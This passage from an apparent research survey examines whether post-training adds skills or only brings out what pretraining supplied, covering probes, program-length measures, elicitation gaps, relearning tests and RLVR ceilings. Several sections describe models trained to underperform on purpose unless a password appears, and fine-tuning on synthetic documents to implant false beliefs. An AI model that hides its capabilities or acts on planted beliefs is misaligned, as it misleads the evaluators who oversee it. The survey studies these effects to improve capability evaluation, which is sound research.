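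One question asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Ranking the answers by probability put the correct one first in three of eight pairs, while the probe ranked all eight pairs correctly. In 9% of all the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

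This knowledge is hard to use. The models' most probable answers were correct 21.2% of the time, and choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised this only to 23.7%. Adding the correct answer to the candidates by hand would have raised it to 32.0%. By Li and Liu's definition, correct answers missing from the samples lie outside the models' accessible support at a budget of 1,000 samples, even when a linear classifier can pick them out.

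Ranking a correct answer above the model's own wrong guesses is also easier than producing it, just as a multiple-choice exam is easier than an open one. *Inside-Out* therefore shows that the models store information about the answers, but not that they could state them. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) raises a different objection. It tests whether models can tell if a conclusion follows from its premises, and finds that the signal they use to answer already contains the correct verdict, which is lost only in the last step. If the cause is a general bias towards one verdict, this matters less for *Inside-Out*, because such a bias would not change the order of several answers to the same question. Gekhman and colleagues tested no base models, so their results can't show whether post-training narrows or widens the gap.

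### How much text a new fact takes

Experiments with synthetic documents offer the strongest evidence that later training can add usable knowledge. For *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues had a language model write articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a false claim as true, then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on them with ordinary next-token training. Because the claims are false, the model can't simply have remembered them from pretraining. After training on documents claiming that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the model used the wrong temperature in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. It usually held to plausible claims when another model argued against them.

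The false claims typically took hold after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 1 to 5 million tokens for a single claim and its supporting details. The main experiments used more, about 20 million tokens per claim. Even 1 million tokens is more than LIMA's whole training set, so a small set of example conversations is very unlikely to overturn what a model learned in pretraining.

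The variety of the documents mattered as well as their number. With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, simple paraphrases of one description worked about as well as varied documents on direct questions, but much less well on questions about indirect consequences. Other work suggests that extra documents eventually add little. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), Qwen3-8B accepted false facts 8% of the time with one document per fact, 28% with 100, and 32% with 500.

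Facts that don't contradict what a model has already learned seem to need less training text. Allen-Zhu and Li needed only five short biographies per person, though their models trained on them hundreds of times. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) uses 200 to 300 documents of about 20 tokens each, or roughly 4,000 to 6,000 tokens, for each invented entity in each language. For real documents, *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) generates 49 paraphrases of each source, turning 211,000 tokens into 10.9 million, and adds blog posts, textbook chapters and questions with answers.

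The training method can reduce the amount of synthetic text needed. *DKL* (2026) reports that its method came within about 2% of its best result with synthetic questions and answers only half as long as the source document. A competing method improved by more than 10% when the synthetic text grew from half the document's length to four times its length. Without such help, fine-tuning can fail completely on rare names. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026), a fine-tuned model answered up to 80% of questions that resembled its training data, but it recalled none of the new entities with uncommon names.

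Even after training on millions of tokens, the model did not consistently treat every claim as true. Slocum and colleagues trained it on documents claiming that gravity follows an inverse cube law. It then used the false law to solve physics problems, but when asked to find the errors in a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false.

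## How much information does it take to bring a skill out?

LIMA's thousand examples, URIAL's 1,011-token prompt and the 13 numbers that Morris and colleagues trained are small in different ways. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compare such interventions on one scale by writing each as a computer program and measuring the program's length in bits.

### The shortest program for a task

A task consists of the possible inputs, the possible outputs, a probability for each input and a rule for scoring answers. For grade-school math, the inputs are word problems, and the rule gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to any other. A program's score on the task is its average score over the inputs, weighted by their probabilities. The program can use only the input and what its own code includes.

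The complexity of the task at a target score δ is the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ:

C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }.

For a δ of 90% on grade-school math, this is presumably a large number, because the program has to interpret English, plan the steps and do the arithmetic. Conditional complexity lets the program read a model's weights, θ, without counting them towards its length:

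C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P, given θ) ≥ δ }.

Access to a model's weights cannot make the shortest program for a task longer, because the program can ignore them. Vergara-Browne and colleagues define the information a model contains about a task as how much the weights shorten that program, C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ).

In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that C(T_δ) is high but C(T_δ | θ) is low for many tasks of practical interest, meaning that these tasks require a long program without the model's weights but only a short one with them.

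The definition has to include the target score, δ, because the length of the shortest program depends on it. Any program that scores 90% also scores at least 70%, so complexity can never fall as δ rises, and the last few points may add far more length than the first seventy. Kolmogorov complexity, the older measure that Vergara-Browne and colleagues adapted, is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string exactly, so it doesn't cover solutions that are right only most of the time. With δ included, a curve of score against program length replaces a yes-or-no answer to whether a model "has" a skill.

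### Turning interventions into programs

No algorithm can compute task complexity exactly, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues find upper bounds for it. They write a working program and measure its score. The shortest program with that score can't be longer than theirs. They count the size of a Python script plus any data it loads, but not the code of standard libraries, such as the ones that run language models. They acknowledge that someone could abuse this rule by hiding a solution in a library, and say that they did not.

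They build programs in three ways, matching the kinds of evidence for the hypothesis.

- Examples. The program contains compressed training examples. When it runs, it decodes a batch, trains the model on it, goes on to the next batch, and finally answers the test questions with the tuned model.
- Adapters. The program contains trained numbers that adjust the frozen model. Most of these programs use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains two narrow matrices whose product is added to one of the model's large ones. Each trained number counts as 16 bits, except in a variant that learns how precisely to store it.
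- Prompts. The program contains a compressed prompt, which it decodes and puts before every question. Some prompts consist only of worked examples, while the URIAL version also explains the task.

The compression method is arithmetic coding, with the model itself predicting the text. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all possible first tokens, in proportion to the probabilities the model gives them. It keeps the piece that belongs to the actual first token, divides that piece among the possible second tokens, and so on. Any number inside the final piece identifies the whole text, and a decoder with the same model can retrace the divisions. A narrower piece takes more digits to specify. As Tan, Du and Feng (2026) explain in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, a text x with probability p(x) takes

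−log₂ p(x) bits,

plus a negligible overhead. A token with a probability of one half adds one bit, and a token with a probability of one in a thousand adds about ten.

LIMA's training set has about 750,000 tokens. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, like SmolLM3's, storing each token without any prediction would take about 17 bits, or 1.6 megabytes in total. If a base model predicted the text well enough to compress it to an assumed average of 2 bits per token, the total would be 1.5 million bits, or about 190 kilobytes. Examples that a model already finds predictable therefore add little to the length of the program, which fits the intuition behind the hypothesis.

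### What a few hundred bytes achieve

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face, and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI. They measured math with GSM8K and English-to-French translation with BLEU, which scores overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100. They also used IFEval, which checks whether an answer follows rules such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding commas. Without any help, the pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems.

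| Pretrained model | Test | Program length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | GSM8K | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) | 72.2% |
| Olmo 3 32B | GSM8K | 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) | 78.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | GSM8K | 5 million bits (625 kilobytes) | 67.6% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Translation | 3,992 bits (499 bytes) | 34.4 BLEU |
| Olmo 3 7B | IFEval | 25 million bits (3.1 megabytes) | 68.5% |
| SmolLM3 3B | GSM8K | 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes) | 58.4% |

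The most striking result is in the first row, where a program of 545 bytes, about as long as a short paragraph, was enough for Olmo 3 32B to solve most of the problems. Most of those bytes may be code. The Python script for a prompt program takes 3,704 bits by itself, so if this is a prompt program, as most of the shortest ones are, the compressed prompt adds only 654 bits, or about 82 bytes. That seems far too little to teach a model arithmetic. The translation result is similar, with the 7-billion-parameter model rising from 22.6 to 34.4 BLEU.

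Prompts generally gave the best results at the shortest lengths, examples in the middle range and adapters at the longest. The evidence from using few examples, changing few parameters and changing none therefore describes different parts of the same curve. Changing few parameters takes a relatively large amount of information. Other researchers had compressed the changes made by fine-tuning to about one bit per parameter. For SmolLM3 that comes to 3 billion bits, a hundred times the 30 million that the compressed GSM8K training set takes up.

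Vergara-Browne and colleagues also ran Chen and colleagues' test, which retrains only the output layer, on Olmo 3 7B. The resulting programs were neither short nor accurate. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to restrict "superficial" to what a linear layer can read. Their view supports the objection that the test can mistake an existing skill for a new one.

IFEval, the instruction-following benchmark, has no training set, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues made one. They had Olmo 3 32B Thinking, a model trained by RLVR on the same kind of prompts, write ten answers to each of about 15,000 prompts, and they kept the correct ones after removing duplicates. The programs are short, but like s1's training set, they contain answers from a model that had already been through extensive post-training.

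### Why slow improvement doesn't refute this version

A 545-byte program was enough for Olmo 3 32B to reach 72.2% on GSM8K. Reaching 78.4% took a program 275 times as long, and even the largest programs did not improve on this substantially. Raghavendra and colleagues had counted the same kind of slow gains against the hypothesis. But the shorter program's score supports Vergara-Browne and colleagues' reply that high performance is a different target from maximum performance.

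The definition sets no threshold for program length or score, so if a critic shows that reaching 90% takes a long program, a defender of the hypothesis can always reply that 70% was high enough. The definition is most useful for comparisons, such as whether one model needs a shorter program than another to reach the same score.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest that reaching a model's best possible score on GSM8K may take considerably more information. The post-trained version of SmolLM3 scores 82.8%, while the best program they found for the pretrained Olmo 3 32B, a model ten times its size, scores 78.4%. Olmo 3 32B can very probably do better, so either their methods missed better programs or a higher score requires much more training than they tried.

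GSM8K is also an easy test by the standards of 2026. Morris and colleagues report 95% for a 7-billion-parameter model after training just 120 numbers. Such small interventions may work less well on harder problems. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined several claims about reinforcement learning, including that training on a single example can match training on an entire dataset. It found that many of these results appear only when the model is already well suited to the task. In harder settings, the shortcuts produced little learning, while standard reinforcement learning still worked. If the same is true of short programs, the 545-byte result applies to grade-school math and large models, and is weak evidence about tasks that pretraining covers poorly.

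### How loose the estimates are

The program lengths are all upper limits because shorter programs may exist. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to find some by combining examples with adapters. They fine-tuned a model on a small subset of the data, saved the change to the weights from each batch, then trained a few numbers to scale each change. This did not improve the curve, and they say it is unclear whether the curve is already close to the true minimum or the method failed.

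Some of the estimates are far above the minimum. SmolLM3's GSM8K score levels off only at 50 billion bits, about the size of the model's 3 billion weights at 16 bits each. The program of that length is almost certainly a complete set of fine-tuned weights, so it doesn't need the pretrained ones. But those fine-tuned weights came from training on data that compresses to about 30 million bits. A program that contained the data and repeated the same training should reach the same score at less than a thousandth of the length. The programs built from examples were run with a partly different set of learning rates, which may be why they didn't reach it.

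The estimate is also loose in the other direction, because a 6-gigabyte program could instead contain SmolLM3's post-trained weights and score about 82.8%, not 58.4%. The definition allows this because it counts only the length of the finished program, not the work of producing it. At this length, the curve is therefore almost no evidence of what the pretrained model had learned.

Adapters probably have shorter descriptions too. Tan and colleagues measured how much an adapter can store by training it to memorize sequences of random tokens, which it can't predict. The adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained number on a small model, and 2.0 to 2.5 on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, where the amount was still rising when training stopped. The smallest standard LoRA adapter for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model has 1.15 million trained numbers. At 16 bits each, they take up 2.3 megabytes, but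 at the measured 2 bits they hold only about 290 kilobytes of information. Nobody has shown how to shrink the file that far without losing accuracy.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also trained their adapters only by supervised fine-tuning. Morris and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs much less information. Training their 13 parameters gave 91% on GSM8K with reinforcement learning, but only 83% with supervised fine-tuning. They suggest that the model may already have stored the knowledge and needed only to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. Their model was already instruction-tuned, and a pretrained checkpoint might need more information.

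A more basic problem is that nobody can measure C(T_δ), the complexity of the task without a model, because that would require finding the shortest program that solves the task from scratch. Without C(T_δ), there is no way to calculate how much information a model contains about a task, or to confirm that the task was hard. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest that the information a model contains about a harmful task could measure how much releasing its weights helps someone carry out that task, but this also requires knowing C(T_δ).

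The best available substitute is to run the same methods on a model with random weights. A random Olmo 3 7B scored at most 1.1% on GSM8K, against 67.6% for the pretrained version. On IFEval the random model reached 26.6%, probably because some rules, such as avoiding commas, are easy to obey by accident. The GSM8K training data alone evidently can't produce the skill with these methods. The random model lacks something that pretraining provides for the added bits to act on, rather than room to store what it learns. Tan and colleagues found that an adapter can memorize at least as much on a random model as on a pretrained one, once training can adjust the scale of the model's output.

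Program length also leaves out computing time. A short program containing only the rules of chess and a learning algorithm can train a very strong player through self-play, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did in 2017. Such a program would create the skill while it ran. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' definition excludes tasks like this from the hypothesis because their complexity is low even without a model. But nobody can measure that complexity, so it is hard to know which tasks to exclude. By contrast, Li and Liu's definition of elicitation sets a budget for search and further training as well as for sampling.

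### Does post-training's effect support the hypothesis?

Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated the measurements on post-trained versions of SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 7B. SmolLM3's best score rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. Beyond about 10,000 bits, much of which is Python code, longer programs hardly improved the post-trained models' scores. They conclude that pretraining makes strong performance accessible and that post-training "collapses" the complexity of reaching it.

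These results support the hypothesis well at scores that both the pretrained and post-trained versions can reach. Pretrained Olmo 3 7B can score 67.6% on GSM8K with a 625-kilobyte program, so post-training saves the user from having to supply that program. The program is tiny compared with the roughly 24 terabytes of text used in pretraining. The support is weaker for SmolLM3's higher scores. None of the programs tested brought its pretrained version close to 82.8%, so the experiment doesn't show that this performance was accessible before later training.

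The comparison also attributes some effects of mid-training to post-training, because the pretrained checkpoints date from before mid-training. SmolLM3 went through 3.2 trillion tokens of mid-training, about 85 times the 37.5 billion tokens in its post-training data. Olmo 3 7B had 150 billion tokens of mid-training and 45 billion of post-training. Mid-training is still next-token prediction, so a defender of the hypothesis could count its contribution as pretraining. Starting the comparison from the checkpoint after mid-training would show how much of the collapse happened in post-training itself.

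Another complication is that both models' post-training data included training material for GSM8K and IFEval, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge. A model that has already been trained for a test needs few extra instructions to do well on it. To separate this effect, they ran the same comparison on translation and on e-SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. They show the results as curves in an appendix but don't discuss what they imply for the collapse.

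Vergara-Browne and colleagues say in their summary for the ICML conference that the results ground the intuition "that post-training does not add much new information". The experiments support a narrower claim, because they show how little information is enough for one test at a time, with a separate program for each. An assistant has to do thousands of things with the same weights, and the programs for all of them together could be much longer. Real post-training may also add far more information than the minimum.

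Tan and colleagues came closer to measuring what training adds. They trained the same adapter on three-digit addition in two ways, by supervised fine-tuning and by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Both raised accuracy from 77% to about 94%. To separate memorizing the examples from learning the task, they compared how well the model compressed its training answers with how well it compressed new ones. The model stored about 193 bits specific to the 2,000 training examples after supervised fine-tuning and about 57 after reinforcement learning, though the adapter had room for millions. These figures exclude whatever the model learned about addition in general, which matters most for the hypothesis.

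They also planted secret codes in the training data for another task, which a model could give only if it had memorized them. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes. Reinforcement learning stored none, because the model almost never guessed the right code and so was almost never rewarded. Post-training can therefore add information that pretraining did not supply, but the amount depends on the method.

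*Learning is Forgetting* (2026) used a different measure to compare checkpoints of Meta's Llama models, and found that the post-trained ones consistently held more information about human preferences than the pretrained and mid-trained ones. It describes pretraining as giving a model its core knowledge of meaning, and post-training as adding information about preferences and particular tasks. This fits the format claim well, since preferences largely concern which of several possible answers to give. Neither this result nor the sharp drop in program length settles whether post-training also adds skill.

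## How can a hidden skill be told from a missing one?

In July 2020, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen reminded GPT-3 users that "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence," a point that applies to any test of a language model. His reason, quoted with the remark in the MetaFilter discussion thread *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), was that he eventually found a prompt and settings that worked in the great majority of cases where GPT-3 had failed him. Some failures had little to do with what the model knew. Gwern's *GPT 3* documents how the model's way of splitting text into tokens damaged its performance on a variety of tasks.

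*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives good answers to a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the capability itself. Asking a model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but putting a French–English dictionary in the prompt is not. One reasonable prompt that works is enough to show that a model possesses a skill, but showing that it lacks the skill would mean ruling out every reasonable prompt.

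Even a good score doesn't prove that a model has a skill if guessing could explain the score. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% on a four-option biology test, compared with 25% for random choice.

### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score on a particular test and the score it would get if the testers brought out everything it can do. Nobody can observe the second score, so any measured gap is a minimum. *Frontier Lag* (2026) concludes that a claim about a model's capabilities is a claim about a testing configuration unless it specifies how the testers elicited those capabilities. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) makes this explicit by treating a success rate as a function of the model and six features of the test: the protocol, the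 tasks, the information available, the environment, the software around the model and the budget.

A model's score can vary greatly with the amount of elicitation. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a 2025 forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put such gains on a common scale by asking how much extra training compute would have bought the same improvement. The compute-equivalent gain is

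C′ / C,

where C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the compute that a model without the improvement would have needed to match its score. Most of the prompting, tool and tuning techniques they surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold one. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. They relied on other researchers' published results and don't have high confidence in any single estimate.

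The figures for InstructGPT fit the claim that post-training mostly supplies format. Its inexpensive tuning improved instruction following more than a 3,900-fold increase in compute would have. On some other language benchmarks, it helped more than a 130-fold increase would have, and on many others it gave no gain.

In the more recent *More compute, more capability*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) varied only the number of tokens a model could use on each task. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. On cybersecurity tasks, AISI estimated each model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million.

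Long tasks need more tokens, so a tight limit cuts them off first and makes a model look worst at the tasks that are hardest to judge. AISI therefore treats a score as a lower bound if it is still rising when the test stops. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model's score leveled off within its usual token budget. A plateau like this is better evidence that a model has reached its limit, but it only shows that more tokens would not help. Another prompt or a little tuning might still raise the score.

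The evaluators' gap also covers more than latent skill. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists tools such as internet access among its elicitation techniques, alongside better prompts and choosing the best of several answers. This suits an institute that wants to know what people could do with a model, but the superficial alignment hypothesis is about what a model learned in pretraining, which excludes facts it looks up on the internet. A larger token limit, by contrast, adds no outside information.

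### The relearning test

Fine-tuning can reach skills that no known prompt brings out, but it may also teach them. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that when fine-tuning restores a behavior that safety training had removed, it isn't necessarily clear whether the tuning elicited the behavior or introduced it again. A relearning test tries to tell the two apart by counting examples. Testers fine-tune the model in question and a control model that never had the skill, using the same examples and method, and compare how many each needs to reach the same score:

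relearning ratio = examples the control needs / examples the tested model needs.

Suppose a model translates only 5% of Basque sentences correctly. The control is a model of the same size with the same pretraining, except that its developers removed all Basque text from the data. The numbers in the table are invented for illustration.

| Fine-tuning examples | Tested model | Control |
|---|---|---|
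| 0 | 5% | 2% |
| 10 | 60% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 12% |
| 50,000 | 75% | 60% |

The tested model reaches 60% after 10 examples and the control after 50,000, a ratio of 5,000. Ten sentence pairs contain perhaps a hundred Basque words, far too few to learn to translate new sentences, so the model must already have known the language. If it had needed 40,000 examples, the ratio would have been 1.25, suggesting that it had to learn Basque almost from scratch. If it had needed 2,000, a ratio of 25, pretraining would have supplied something useful, such as part of the vocabulary, and fine-tuning the rest. The test therefore measures how much of a skill the model had before fine-tuning, and the result depends on the target score, as the length of the shortest program does.

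The control matters because some behaviors are easy for any model to learn. Ten examples might teach a model to end every answer with the word "over", but that wouldn't show that the habit had been hidden in its weights. The LIMA experiments had no such control.

A suitable control is hard to get. The random-weights model that Vergara-Browne and colleagues used lacks English as well as arithmetic, so beating it shows that pretraining helped but not that pretraining supplied arithmetic. An older or smaller base model differs from the model being tested in many ways. The ideal control would differ only in the skill being tested, and making one usually requires another pretraining run.

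### A skill hidden on purpose

Greenblatt and colleagues did not need a control because they themselves hid the skills. They fine-tuned models of about 7 billion parameters to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate the answers of a much weaker model. The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" They then fine-tuned these password-locked models again without the password. The models' score with the password was the benchmark for full recovery.

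The four main tasks were writing code, solving competition math problems, explaining the mistake in a piece of code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU. On the three tasks with long answers, a single high-quality demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and training on 512 wasn't much better than training on 4. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations, possibly because a one-letter answer carries less information than a worked solution and is easier to memorize.

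Models tuned on demonstrations from only one area of math also recovered their skills in the others. A model with both code and math locked could recover one after training on the other, even when each had its own password. A few demonstrations in one area could hardly have taught the content of another, so the tuning must mostly have made the model use skills it already had.

In three situations, recovery fell short.

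- On explaining code mistakes, scores stayed well below the level with the password, however many reference explanations the model trained on. Training on answers from the strong model itself closed the gap, which suggests that the reference explanations were hard for the locked model to imitate.
- With demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often remained far below their hidden ability.
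- With no demonstrations, only a reward for correct answers, the result depended on the starting point. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the performance on code and code explanations. On math it did much worse, because the weak model that the locked one imitated almost never found a correct solution to reward.

The skill was certainly there in all three cases, so even fine-tuning can fail to reveal a skill that a model has.

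Hidden skills in ordinary models may be harder to reach than these locked ones. Greenblatt and colleagues trained the strong behavior specifically for each task just before locking it, which probably made it easier to recover. Some of the locks were also fragile. On two of the four tasks, fine-tuning on the weak model's own answers slightly raised the score, though those answers could hardly have taught the skill. Misra and colleagues' eight wrong sums had a similar effect on a model that had never been locked.

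To check whether the locks were easy to undo because fine-tuning had installed them, the researchers trained small 18-million-parameter models from scratch on a toy task of applying a sequence of simple functions to four numbers. Models locked from the start of training took two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models locked by fine-tuning, but the number was still small.

The experiment partly supports the superficial alignment hypothesis. A skill that is already present can return after one or a few examples, so the rapid gains in LIMA and similar studies are consistent with elicitation. But not all the skills Greenblatt and colleagues recovered came from pretraining. They had used reinforcement learning to make the strong model better at explaining code mistakes before they hid that ability. As with s1 and LIMO, quick recovery shows that a model has a skill, but not which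 stage of training supplied it.

### A topic removed from pretraining

O'Brien and colleagues made the kind of control that the relearning test needs. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The models were identical except that some were trained without most of the text on one sensitive area of biology. The researchers flagged documents with a list of keywords, and in some versions they then used a small classifier to choose which flagged documents to remove. The strictest filter removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the mid-training documents. Filtering added less than 1% to the training compute, even in the version that used the most.

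The researchers measured knowledge of the topic in two ways. One was a multiple-choice test, from which they had removed questions that other models could answer using only the answer choices. In the other, the model scored each possible answer separately, so it couldn't compare them. They measured general ability with MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading. The table gives scores in percent for the unfiltered model and the range across four filtered ones.

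| Test | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Topic, multiple choice | 43.0 | 34.0–36.8 |
| Topic, answers scored separately | 36.3 | 24.4–26.8 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 43.2–44.8 |
| Average of the four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5–57.9 |

Filtering lowered the second topic score to about chance. It did little harm to general ability, changing the average score by between −0.5 and +1.8 points. Within that average, a gain on one of the reading tests offset a slight loss on MMLU, which includes biology questions.

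The filtered models resisted relearning the topic through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about it. Models that had learned the topic in pretraining and only had it suppressed in post-training withstood less than a tenth as much training. This is the result the relearning test should produce, since hidden knowledge should return quickly and missing knowledge slowly. Training on unrelated text didn't raise the filtered models' topic scores either.

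A failed experiment shows how a relearning test can mislead. O'Brien and colleagues also trained filtered models on documents that made false claims about the topic, expecting their scores to drop further, but the scores often rose. Since false documents can't teach correct facts, the researchers suspect that the models had become better at exploiting shortcuts in the test.

This is good evidence for a practical version of the knowledge claim. The later training was about 400 times the size of LIMA's dataset, yet it did not make up for what the filter had removed from pretraining. It is weaker evidence for a strict ceiling on what later training can teach, because 300 million tokens is less than a thousandth of what the models saw in pretraining, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't very much. They also tested only one topic, on small models that had not learned it especially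 well. Slocum and colleagues implanted individual claims with much less text, though those claims were narrow.

Filtering removed facts but left the ability to use them, since the filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. By Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, this doesn't count as possessing the knowledge, because the prompt supplied it, but it does show that the models could read and apply a technical passage without training on the subject. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the capabilities claim, because a skill such as multi-step reasoning is learned from text of every kind and would be hard to filter out.

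Style behaves differently from factual knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another team had pretrained on data with toxic text filtered out, and found that these models weren't consistently better than unfiltered ones at resisting later fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that a precise fact comes from a small number of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness needs no precise knowledge. If they are right, a model can pick up a style quickly whether or not its pretraining data contained much of it. So if a thousand examples quickly change a model's style, that is only weak evidence that it had already learned the style in pretraining.

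## Can reinforcement learning reach answers the base model could not?

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model learns only from its own attempts and a checker's verdicts on them, without example solutions. RLVR is therefore a good test of whether later training can add a skill that pretraining did not supply.

### How RLVR works

Developers give the model a problem and sample several answers, often 8 or 16. A program compares each final answer with the known solution, or runs tests if the answer is code, and awards 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the passing answers more probable and the failing ones less so. This cycle repeats with the updated model and a new batch of problems, often hundreds of times.

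GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm, scores each answer against the others in its group:

score = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If two of eight answers pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing answer scores +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. These scores determine how much training raises or lowers the probability of each answer. If all eight fail, their scores are the same and the model learns nothing from the problem. Training can therefore strengthen only the kinds of solution that the model already finds occasionally, which is the main reason to expect a ceiling.

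### Counting what a model can reach

Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k,

and pass@k is the average of this over all the problems. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance on each of 100 problems. After RLVR, it has a 90% chance on 70 of them and no chance on the other 30. These figures are invented, but they show how the two models can swap places.

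| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 63% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 70% |
| 60 | 70.2% | 70% |
| 256 | 99.4% | 70% |

The trained model is far better if you take the first answer, but the base model is better if you can check 256 answers to each problem and keep a correct one. The curves cross at 60 attempts because training made the model reliable on most of the problems and useless on the rest. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) give the same explanation in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* for the crossings that other researchers have observed.

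### Evidence for a ceiling

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on math, code and math problems with pictures. For math, they used Qwen2.5 base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, along with versions that other teams had trained with RLVR without supervised fine-tuning first. For code and problems with pictures, they started from models that already had some post-training, because RLVR is less stable and less effective on base models for those tasks. Each pair of models received the same prompts, without worked examples.

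The trained models scored higher with one attempt, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva math benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Two RLVR models with especially strong AIME scores started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models, but they also eventually fell behind. Results on coding and image tasks followed the same pattern.

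The gap widened during training. In one experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 other problems from the same collection and on MATH500. The scores are percentages.

| Training steps | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
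| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The first 150 training steps more than doubled both single-attempt scores but hardly changed the scores with 256 attempts. Longer training raised the single-attempt scores only slightly and lowered the 256-attempt score on the new problems by about 5 points.

Yue and colleagues write that base models "consistently surpass" the trained ones as the number of attempts increases, but some of their figures don't fit this. When they trained the same model with six different algorithms, three of the trained versions scored 0.1 to 0.6 points above the base model on the new problems at 256 attempts, and all six scored above it on MATH500, by up to 1.2 points. These margins are too small to show that training widened the range of problems the model can solve, but the results do show that a modest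 amount of RLVR can make a model much more reliable without narrowing that range.

The base model also solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in at least one attempt, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Among about 50 coding problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed. That problem would be a counterexample to a strict ceiling if the starting model couldn't solve it, but more attempts might have produced a solution.

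Yue and colleagues then used perplexity to test whether the base model could have written the trained model's answers. Under the base model, these answers were about as predictable as its own most typical ones. This suggests that training concentrated the model on solutions it was already likely to produce, though the test covered only two AIME problems, with 16 answers from each model.

"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" concludes that the reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) comes from the base model and stays within its bounds. The paper limits this conclusion to current methods and leaves open whether scaling up the training could change the result. It argues that there are too many possible word sequences to explore at random, so the model has to rely on what pretraining makes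 likely. Attempts that stray from this are usually nonsense and earn no reward.

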